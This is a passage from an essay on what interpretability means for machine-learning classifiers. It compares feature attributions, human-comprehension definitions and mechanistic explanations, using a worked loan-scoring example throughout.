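Adding axioms narrows the choice of method. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties together: local accuracy, zero attribution for missing features, and a guarantee that a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Sundararajan and colleagues made uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that researchers have found counterexamples to those claims, and they prove four replacements.

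Two methods that both satisfy completeness and linearity can disagree. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the score of 1 entirely to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the score stays at 0 until both have changed. Whichever feature changes second gets the credit, and Shapley values average over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the first answer but admit that the preference seems "somewhat subjective". These axioms also don't determine which baseline to use. Impossibility theorems further limit what complete and linear attributions can reveal about a model.

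### One refusal, two baselines

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 2. Relative to this baseline, the refused applicant's income contributes 2·(3 − 4) = −2, and the debt contributes −(4 − 2) = −2. If the baseline is instead an applicant with no income and no debt, income contributes 2·3 = 6 and debt contributes −4. Integrated Gradients and SHAP (with independent features) agree with each other for both baselines.

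| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline's score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Sum | Applicant's score minus baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| (0, 0) | −4 | +6 | −4 | +2 | −2 + 4 = +2 |

Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness. The attribution to income changes sign because the applicant's income of 3 is below the average of 4 but above 0. The applicant and the lender's formula are the same in both rows, but the first row shows why the applicant scored lower than the average applicant, and the second shows why they scored higher than someone with no income and no debt.

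*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, supports this reading. It reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, so a request for an explanation always has the form "Why P rather than Q?" The baseline can serve as Q. If so, some baselines suit a question better than others. An applicant who asks why the lender refused presumably means "rather than approved". The first row fits that question because the lender would have approved the average applicant. The second row compares one refusal with another, since the lender would also have refused someone with no income and no debt.

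SHAP's attributions can also change while the baseline and the lender's formula stay the same, because the −2 and −2 depend on income and debt being independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the expected score given the features revealed so far, and treat independence as a simplification. Suppose income and debt tend to rise together, so that someone who is 10,000 above average on one is expected to be 5,000 above average on the other. Learning that the applicant's income is 3 then lowers the expected debt from 2 to 1.5, and learning that the debt is 4 raises the expected income from 4 to 5. Averaging over the two orders of revealing the features gives −2.75 for income and −1.25 for debt, which still sum to −4.

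*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that specialists disagree about which version to use. Some prefer to treat features as independent because they want to measure the effect of changing one feature on its own. Others object that this evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in practice.

### Choosing a baseline

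Baselines also make a large difference for photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of Integrated Gradients on 500 images with three baselines. On DiffID, a benchmark measure where higher is better, the method scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. *FRInGe* (2026) calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail" and reviews attempts to make it less arbitrary, such as averaging over many baselines drawn from the data. But someone still has to choose which data to draw from, and that choice changes what the attributions explain. For example, an applicant could be compared with all applicants or only with approved ones.

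Other specialists accept that attributions depend on the baseline and ask researchers to be open about it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear which question is being asked, but warns that an average that never occurs in reality may be a poor choice. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution. Neither paper is about classifiers, but the argument applies to them too because the formulas are the same.

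In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue instead that each input to a classifier has a best baseline. They reason that a baseline should be neutral, so it should lie on the decision boundary, within the range of the data and as close as possible to the input. Their algorithm searches for candidates by moving from an input towards random examples of whichever class currently has the lower probability, repeating this until the two classes are equally likely. In their experiments, which used only synthetic data, baselines that met all three conditions gave every feature a positive attribution towards the predicted class. Other baselines gave a mixture of signs, which they regard as less reliable.

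The lender's case shows that this rule can hide differences between applicants. The point on the line closest to the refused applicant has an income of 3.8 and a debt of 3.6, and relative to it the attributions are −1.6 for income and −0.4 for debt. Both count towards refusal, as Morasso and colleagues would want. But because the line is straight, the closest point lies in the same direction for every refused applicant, so income always accounts for four fifths of the total. Someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 8 also scores −2 and gets the same attributions, despite earning more than average and owing four times the average debt. Relative to the average applicant, this person's attributions would be +2 for income and −6 for debt, and these mixed signs describe the situation well.

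The closest point also depends on the units. If the lender recorded debt in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the ratio between the two attributions would change from 4:1 to 400:1. Changing the units doesn't affect the attributions when the baseline is fixed, such as the average applicant.

### Tests with randomised networks

Researchers often judged attribution methods for images by whether the maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector can produce similar pictures without using a network. They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network it is meant to explain.

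The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the attribution maps before and after. If a method explains what the network has learned, its maps should change a great deal. The second test compared maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and photographs.

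Plain gradients and GradCAM, which produces coarser maps from a late layer of the network, passed the test of whether maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, so they could not help anyone find faults in what the network had learned.

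After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and ranking the pixels by the size of their attributions gave a similar order to before. But the signs were scrambled, and when the researchers took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had been randomised. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the input's structure whatever the network does. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, so a white digit on a black background will stand out even if the weights are random, and someone looking only at the map could mistake it for an explanation.

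Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the failures might be due to the images. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so the maps for trained and random networks could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks where the correct map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

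Yona and Greenfeld accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be too weak to rank methods, because both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed their version. Their evidence is mostly example maps, so the 2018 warning about judging by eye applies to it. It also does not answer the objection to the maps that stayed the same on ordinary photographs, since those still gave no information about the weights. Sarpong and Commey now treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Their survey lists Integrated Gradients as passing both checks and omits the mixed result.

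### What specialists now claim

Sarpong and Commey survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They identify five choices that can determine an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, how to alter the input, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. They consider dependence on the baseline "the correct behaviour", as long as researchers state their baseline and do not present the result as the only possible one. Their ten-item checklist for publications includes the baseline, the exact output the attribution explains, and at least one of the 2018 sanity checks.

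Sarpong and Commey apply the same reasoning to disagreements between methods. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but someone still has to make the choices. In a loan refusal that would probably be the lender, who could correctly tell the same applicant either that income counted for them or that it counted against them.

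The survey also warns against reading a feature's attribution as the effect of changing that feature. Income has an attribution of +6, but another 10,000 of income would add 2, not 6, to the applicant's score.

Sarpong and Commey define attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among its features, and interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour "from its structure alone". They do not claim that attributions make a model interpretable. By these definitions, a network with millions of weights might not be interpretable even if an analyst produced a complete attribution for every decision. The lender's formula would be interpretable without any attributions.

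## The view that interpretability is human comprehension

People who tie interpretability to comprehension judge it by whether someone has understood the classifier. They would say that a loan officer who has an attribution for every past decision but cannot tell what the network will do with the next application has plenty of data but no interpretation. They use "interpretable" much as others use "legible" for handwriting, where legibility depends partly on the page and partly on the reader.

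### Definitions that include a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim require "understandable terms" but do not say what the person should understand. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller more specifically defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller calls a list of causes a causal attribution, and doubts that most lay users could make sense of one however an engineer presented it. An explanation also requires someone to select the few causes relevant to the question and communicate them to the person who asked.

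Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. That answer would be useless to someone who asked why the label wasn't "fly", because flies also have six legs. In Miller's simplified table, beetles and flies differ only in their number of eyes. Räz (2024) objects in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that not all explanations involve a contrast. That seems right for someone who is curious about how the program works, but a refused applicant nearly always has a contrast in mind.

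*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates two things people might want to understand. One is how the model works, which Lipton calls transparency. The other is whatever else can be learned from it after training, for example which past cases it treats as similar to this one. Lipton then divides transparency into three kinds:

- Simulatability, in the strict sense, means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
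- Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Other researchers use "simulatability" more broadly. In *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position*, Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025) use it to mean how easily a person can predict the model's output for new inputs. This broader sense is more useful for comparing explanations, because someone might predict well from a good summary without repeating any of the model's arithmetic.

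Lipton points out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can follow a doctor's neurons, and a doctor may reach a diagnosis by one process and later explain it by another. Anyone who demands transparency from a classifier therefore asks for more than they get from people, and Lipton warns that some versions of this demand would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks.

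### What a boundary or a heat map leaves out

The simple classifier discussed earlier sorts 784-pixel pictures of clothing into ten categories. Its boundary between any two categories is flat, the simplest shape a boundary can have, and an analyst who has the boundary's 784 weights and constant knows it exactly. But people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, according to research that Rudin cites. If a colleague asked whether longer sleeves would make the classifier label a shirt as a coat, the analyst would have to put a new picture through the formula to find out.

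A computer can do the calculation instantly, but it could run the original classifier just as quickly. The boundary therefore gives the analyst nothing they did not already have from the model.

Heat maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky and two maps, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so a person can't tell from them which label the network would choose. Rudin adds that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem from readers.

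Explaining the difference between the two logits would partly fix this by showing which pixels favour "husky" over "flute". The person would still not know whether the network had responded to the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur, and would have little basis for predicting its answer for a different dog.

### Models that people can read as built

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building models that people can read rather than explaining black boxes. This usually means restricting a model's form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with known facts about the subject. For instance, a designer might require that a patient's estimated risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes review papers for not distinguishing between designing such a model and explaining an opaque one.

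The main example compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm produced from data on Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but the list is about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

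A short list leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. Readers can also find faults in the rules themselves. For a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, the list predicts no arrest. It predicts an arrest when she turns 21 and no arrest again when she turns 24, although her record has not changed. A judge could notice this in a minute or two and decide how much weight to give the prediction. A judge would also see that the list does not use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS does not use it either, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

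Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate when the data has meaningful features, contrary to what many engineers assume. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and that the team gained more from understanding the results and correcting the data. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owners published it, so the comparison shows that a readable model can replace a secret one, but not that it can replace a deep network. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large lead and that interpretability is much harder to define.

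Unlike an explanation added afterwards, the rules of a readable model cannot misdescribe it, because they are the model. This does not guarantee that people understand them. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, observes that philosophers have mostly written about opaque models, and turns to simple ones because it is also unclear what interpretability means for them.

### Explaining a network and interpreting the explanation

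Beisbart (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, points out that what interpretability is depends on what explanation and understanding are. Philosophers have long argued about both, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use that literature to reach the surprising conclusion that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are.

On one classic account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. Erasmus and colleagues apply this to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade can be deduced from the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. This deduction is enormously long, but its length does not make it invalid. They argue similarly for three other accounts, on which explanations cite statistical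 laws, causal processes or mechanisms.

In their view, complexity can destroy understanding, because understanding also depends on the person. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number. Someone who will only enter positive numbers can replace that rule with "the output equals the input". Other ways are to substitute an approximation or to translate unfamiliar terms into familiar ones.

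This definition excludes the copied file that caused trouble for the boundary view. A copy of a network is exactly as hard to understand as the original, so it does not count as an interpretation, but a boundary or a LIME explanation may count if it makes the network easier to understand. However, the definition also admits interpretations that help very little. A list of half a million weights, for example, is presumably slightly easier to understand than a list of a million. The definition needs a minimum level of understanding that an interpretation must reach, and Erasmus and colleagues do not set one.

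Some philosophers would also refuse to call the enormous deduction an explanation, because they think an explanation has to suit its audience. *XAI Handbook* (2021) first defines an explanation as a description of one or more facts, then revises this because most textbook definitions give understanding as the purpose. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and that doing so is part of learning. The disagreement matters little, because both sides could accept that the hospital has all the weights and that the radiologist does not understand the grade.

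Whether a person understands a classifier depends partly on how exact understanding has to be. The philosopher Henk de Regt, whose work Erasmus and colleagues summarise, holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". By that standard, a loan officer who knows that income helps, debt hurts and income counts twice as much as debt understands a good deal about the lender's formula, even if the officer has forgotten the constant.

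If so, a simplified explanation might give understanding even though it is false. Physics students learn about motion from slopes without friction, which do not exist. Sarkar argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect. Michael Strevens, another philosopher in the same summary, holds that the explanation one grasps must be correct. The frictionless slope is harmless because physicists know which assumption is false and roughly how much difference it makes. A surrogate model could be harmless in the same way if the analyst reported where it differs from the original and by how much. Without that information, its user cannot tell whether it differs from the original in the current case.

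### Whether understanding is what people want

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for it often want something else, such as a justification or an assurance that there is no discrimination. If so, they should look for the most direct way to get it. A regulator who suspects that a lender treats women differently could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without needing to understand the model. Grote argues similarly in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the opacity of medical models matters to the extent that it stops them from working in new settings or stops doctors from using them well.

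Testing a classifier works when people can say what they are worried about, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for interpretability rests on the fact that they often can't. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine rather than the illness. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital using the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthma patients alive. Both patterns were real features of the data, so measuring accuracy on more data from the same source would not have exposed them, and nobody had reason to design a special test before noticing them.

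Once someone has noticed such a fault, people can test every later model for it. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger for known dangers than for ones nobody has thought of.

### Understanding for whom

A radiologist may not understand an explanation that an engineer does. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect experts in a subject to group facts in ways that outsiders do not, and sometimes to prefer a larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller and more opaque one. They also distinguish bedside decisions, where a doctor has little time, from scientific work, where a reader may have days. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone making a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance.

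For critics such as Agarwal and colleagues, who wanted a measure free of human bias, this is a reason to keep people out of the definition. Another response is to specify the audience in the claim, as Araújo and colleagues report that Zhou and Danks do. They treat interpretability as something a model has for a specific group, such as engineers, users or the people its decisions affect. "Loan officers can use this model's rules to catch data-entry errors" is a claim about particular people and a particular task, and it is true or false regardless of who checks it. The drawback is that "this model is interpretable" is then incomplete, like "this ladder is long enough". A law that required interpretable classifiers would have to specify who must be able to understand what about them.

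### Explanations that satisfy and mislead

People can also feel that they understand when they don't. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, whose income is 3 and whose debt is 4, "We refuse anyone who owes more than a year's income." This reason is clear and fits the case, but it is false, because someone with an income of 10 and a debt of 12 scores 20 − 12 − 4 = 4, and the lender approves them. The applicant might believe it, pay the debt down to 2.5 and apply again. The new score would be 6 − 2.5 − 4 = −0.5, and the lender would refuse again.

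Several writers worry that a human standard will encourage explanations that are persuasive but misleading. Lipton warns that optimising explanations to please people may produce such explanations, deliberately or not, and compares them to college admissions decisions that cite "leadership" and conceal racial discrimination. Araújo and colleagues cite Herman's warning that researchers who rely on human judgements may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to win trust or get someone to act in a positive way, though a lender could use the same reasoning to justify misleading applicants.

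The danger is real, but it counts against measuring satisfaction more than against requiring comprehension. Miller's definition is about understanding the cause of a decision, and an applicant who believes in the wrong cause has not understood it. The difficulty is telling the two apart, and some experiments do this better than others. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three:

- In forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
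- In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

People could easily choose the lender's false reason in a forced choice. The reason would also do fairly well in forward simulation, since people with large debts do tend to be refused. Counterfactual simulation would show that the reason is false, because the applicant would say any debt up to 3 is low enough for approval when the true limit is 2. It would also reveal the error in Rudin's race-based surrogate if an experimenter asked about changing only a defendant's race.

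### Ranking models before anyone has tested them

If interpretability is defined as human understanding, no one can rank models by it until someone runs experiments with people. An engineer choosing among a hundred candidate models cannot recruit volunteers to test each one, but can count each model's rules immediately.

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for such counts as proxies, meaning measurable properties that stand in for understanding. They consider proxies most appropriate once studies with people have validated them, but accept that they may also suit methods at an early stage, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Rudin builds a proxy into training. CORELS looks for the model that minimises

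(share of training examples misclassified) + λ · (size of the model),

where size is the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a further rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A model's size is a reasonable but fallible guide to its interpretability. Lipton notes that a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A small model can also be easy to read but implausible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a hypothetical model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days, which anyone who knows about weather would reject. The paper therefore distinguishes how readable a model is from whether it fits existing knowledge and whether it serves its user's purpose.

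Short formulas can mislead in subtler ways. In another of Lipton's examples, a linear model predicts the risk of flu partly from whether people have been vaccinated. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who can predict the model's outputs perfectly might still see a positive weight and conclude that vaccines cause flu, when the more likely reason is that vulnerable people get vaccinated more often.

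So the objection is correct, and advocates of comprehension have to accept it. Their position is much like that of drug developers, who can make informed guesses about which compounds will work but have to run trials to find out.

### Requiring truth and understanding separately

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, reports a compromise proposal to judge explanations both on how understandable they are and on how accurately they describe the system's mechanics. These criteria can conflict, since a fully accurate account of a deep network would include every parameter.

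The lender's refusal shows what the compromise gets right and where it needs repair.

| What the lender gives the applicant | Is it true of the classifier? | Can the applicant follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We refuse anyone who owes more than a year's income." | No | Yes |
| The whole program in machine code | Yes | No |
| "At your income, a debt below 2 would have been enough." | Yes | Yes |
| "Compared with having no income and no debt, your income added 6 points." | Yes | Yes, apparently |

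The compromise correctly rejects the first two and accepts the third. The fourth, the attribution from the zero baseline, passes both tests because it is true and uses only familiar words. But it may well lead the applicant to believe, falsely, that income was not the problem and that earning more would not help. An extra 10,000 of income would have raised the score to exactly zero, and anything more would have brought approval.

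It would be better to apply both requirements to what the person believes afterwards. An explanation succeeds if the applicant's resulting beliefs about the classifier are true and answer the question. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin et al., 2018) suggests that a why-question has been answered when one can no longer ask why. That would be a poor test on its own, because an applicant who believes a false reason also stops asking.

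Faithfulness also needs a fuller definition. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's logic, and says this is hard to check because people have no access to that logic. "Logic" could refer to the labels, the scores or the steps of the program. For example, only one of the two programs that compute the lender's score starts by subtracting debt from income, but an applicant who thought the other program did this too would never make a wrong prediction as a result.

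### Two definitions from 2026

Two recent definitions of interpretability give the person different roles. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, say interpretability depends mainly on a model's form. They argue that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its real value or is 1. They compare interpretability to description length, the size of the shortest program that would reproduce the model.

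Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe interpretability as "the interface between a model and a human". A study of image classifiers for art historians, *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), also treats explanation methods partly as interfaces. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that trained a language model called Steerling-8B to fit their definition. The model passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, such as "sports", so that the logit for each possible word-piece y is a sum:

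ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y).

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is whatever the concepts do not account for.

Their definition turns the compromise into five conditions. Three concern the model. The concepts must take part in the actual computation, their contributions must predict, to within a stated error, what happens when someone changes a concept, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in training. The other two concern meaning. Each label must accurately describe its concept, and the concepts together must account for at least a stated share of the prediction. Madsen and colleagues give an example of why the first three are not enough. A concept labeled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. An engineer who turned it up or down would see the predicted effect on the logits but still misunderstand what the model was using.

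Removing the names from the lender's formula shows how the two definitions differ. Written as 2v₁ − v₂ − 4, the formula has the same form and description length as before, so on Gambhir and colleagues' definition it should be just as interpretable. It would fail Madsen and colleagues' requirement for accurate labels, and also Lipton's decomposability, since nobody could give v₁ an intuitive meaning. Erasmus and colleagues count replacing a bare symbol with a meaningful name as interpretation. An applicant would agree with them, because being told to "raise v₁" is no help. An engineer checking the program for arithmetic errors could manage without the names.

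Even the definition by form depends on people. Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and call the concept "user-defined". Madsen and colleagues let whoever applies their definition decide how much of the prediction must be attributed. A developer could set that share at 10%, report that the other 90% was unattributed, and still call the model inherently interpretable.

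Steerling-8B offers some evidence about how much performance a model loses by being readable. It scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which extends Rudin's argument to a kind of model very different from three-rule lists. But Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and the network that computes the concepts is as opaque as any other of its size.

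## The view that only the internal mechanism counts

An applicant can learn the lender's boundary, see the attributions for a refusal and correctly predict the next decision without anyone looking inside the program. Supporters of the mechanistic view consider this a weakness of all three as forms of interpretation. They think an interpretation should explain a model's behaviour by showing how the model gets from the inputs to the score, whereas boundaries and attributions only describe that behaviour.

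### A formula and a lookup table

Suppose the lender accepts only incomes and debts in whole thousands, from 0 to 200,000. One program calculates 2·income − debt − 4, in tens of thousands as before. Another looks up the score in a table of all 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible applications. The two programs agree on every application's score, including the −2 for the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, so they have the same boundary. SHAP uses only the scores, so its attributions also match.

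Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. Depending on where it starts, training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break the requirement because of how they pass a score back through the layers. *Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks* (2020), which extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of features, warns that such methods may reflect "unimportant aspects of model structure rather than the actual decision surface". Supporters of the mechanistic view think the model's structure is what needs explaining.

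Whether it matters which program is running depends on who wants to know. The refused applicant does not need to know, because the same changes to the application would lead to approval under either program, at least until the lender alters its software.

The internal mechanism matters a good deal to an engineer who has to alter the classifier. If the lender decides that debt should have a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, the engineer can change one number in the formula. In the table, the same change affects all 40,200 entries with a debt above zero, and an engineer who expected a formula would look for a weight that isn't there.

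An auditor who doesn't know the program's mechanism can't generalise from tests. If the program is known to be a weighted sum, the scores of three well-chosen applications are enough to work out both weights and the constant, and therefore every other score. If it might be a table, testing 1,000 random applications leaves 39,401 unchecked. If someone had tampered with a single entry, the auditor would have a 97.5% chance of missing it.

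A defender of the boundary can correctly reply that an auditor who had the whole boundary would have nothing left to check. A computer could test all 40,401 applications in a moment, but nobody can test every possible photograph, so auditors of image classifiers must generalise from a sample. The engineer's difficulty remains even with the complete boundary.

### Networks with matching outputs

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, built a neural version of this comparison. They started with a small network that visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. The network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture it draws, a skull, shows everything the network does. They then trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull, and the two pictures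 look identical.

Inside the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. The trained network does not represent the symmetry until its output layer, and changing any one of its weights produces a meaningless distortion. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to "spaghetti code", in which programmers have copied the same logic into many places. These are toy networks that draw one picture each, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in large models, but they show that an engineer can know every output of a network without knowing what an edit will do.

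The same thing can happen with classifiers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, a task with 59 labels. The networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. Some then added the two angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. Others averaged the two points and determined which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in, which they call the Pizza algorithm. For numbers a and b, the logits for a candidate label c follow these formulas, where w sets the spacing around the circle:

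Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the correct answer, so the labels usually agree. But the extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

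Unlike the lender's two programs, these algorithms affect the scores in detectable ways. Zhong and colleagues first suspected a second algorithm because of patterns in the logits and gradients. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence about a mechanism if one looks at more than the labels.

Whether the two algorithms are different depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number from its remainders.

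### Behaviourist and mechanistic interpretation

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the dispute in terms from psychology. In the 1950s, behaviourists tried to explain what people do through stimulus and response, without referring to mental states. They struggled to explain language learning, problem-solving and working memory, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to how the mind represents and processes information. Davies and Khakzar classify feature attributions as behaviourist, along with counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would have received a different label. They divide mechanistic work into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents internally, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations.

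They also use three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns what a system computes, the algorithmic level how it does so, and the implementation level what physically carries out the steps. The lender's line belongs to the computational level. The formula and the table differ at the algorithmic level, and both could run on the same chip.

Davies and Khakzar want to keep behaviourist methods, which they call complementary to mechanistic ones, and point out that doctors still need to know why a network gave a particular output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and calls the division "at best, misleading", because researchers need behavioural data to form plausible ideas about a mechanism. The discovery of the Pizza algorithm supports this. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, classes both attribution and mechanistic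 work as ways of explaining how a model turns inputs into outputs.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offer the most explicit account of what a mechanistic explanation must be, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has to meet four conditions:

- Model-level means that it explains the network itself, not a larger system that includes the network. A chatbot that can search the web is such a system. In the lender's case, the explanation would cover the scoring program but not the clerk who types in the figures.
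- Ontic means that it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The program weighs income against debt" is a useful way to predict the lookup table, but nothing in the table does any weighing.
- Causal-mechanistic means that it follows the process step by step from input to output, without gaps. Citing a correlation, a general law or the program's purpose is not enough.
- Falsifiable means that some observation could prove it wrong. If someone claims that a program doubles the income, an engineer can look for the step that does this, alter it and see whether the scores change as expected.

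Decision boundaries and feature attributions both fail the third condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's. The lender's formula is perfectly faithful to the table in the behavioural sense, but not in the explanatory sense.

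They define only mechanistic interpretability, and they state that other kinds can be useful. The view that only mechanism counts is therefore stronger than their definition and needs a separate argument. The case of the lender's engineer provides one for people who want to modify a model, but the case of the refused applicant does not.

The four conditions also admit what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a "straightforward explanation", a record of every calculation a network performed on a given input. Every network has such a record. It is about the model, refers to real quantities, has no gaps and even amounts to a proof that the input leads to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The mechanistic view thus has the same problem that the boundary view had with the copied file, and the remedy is again to require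 something that people can follow.

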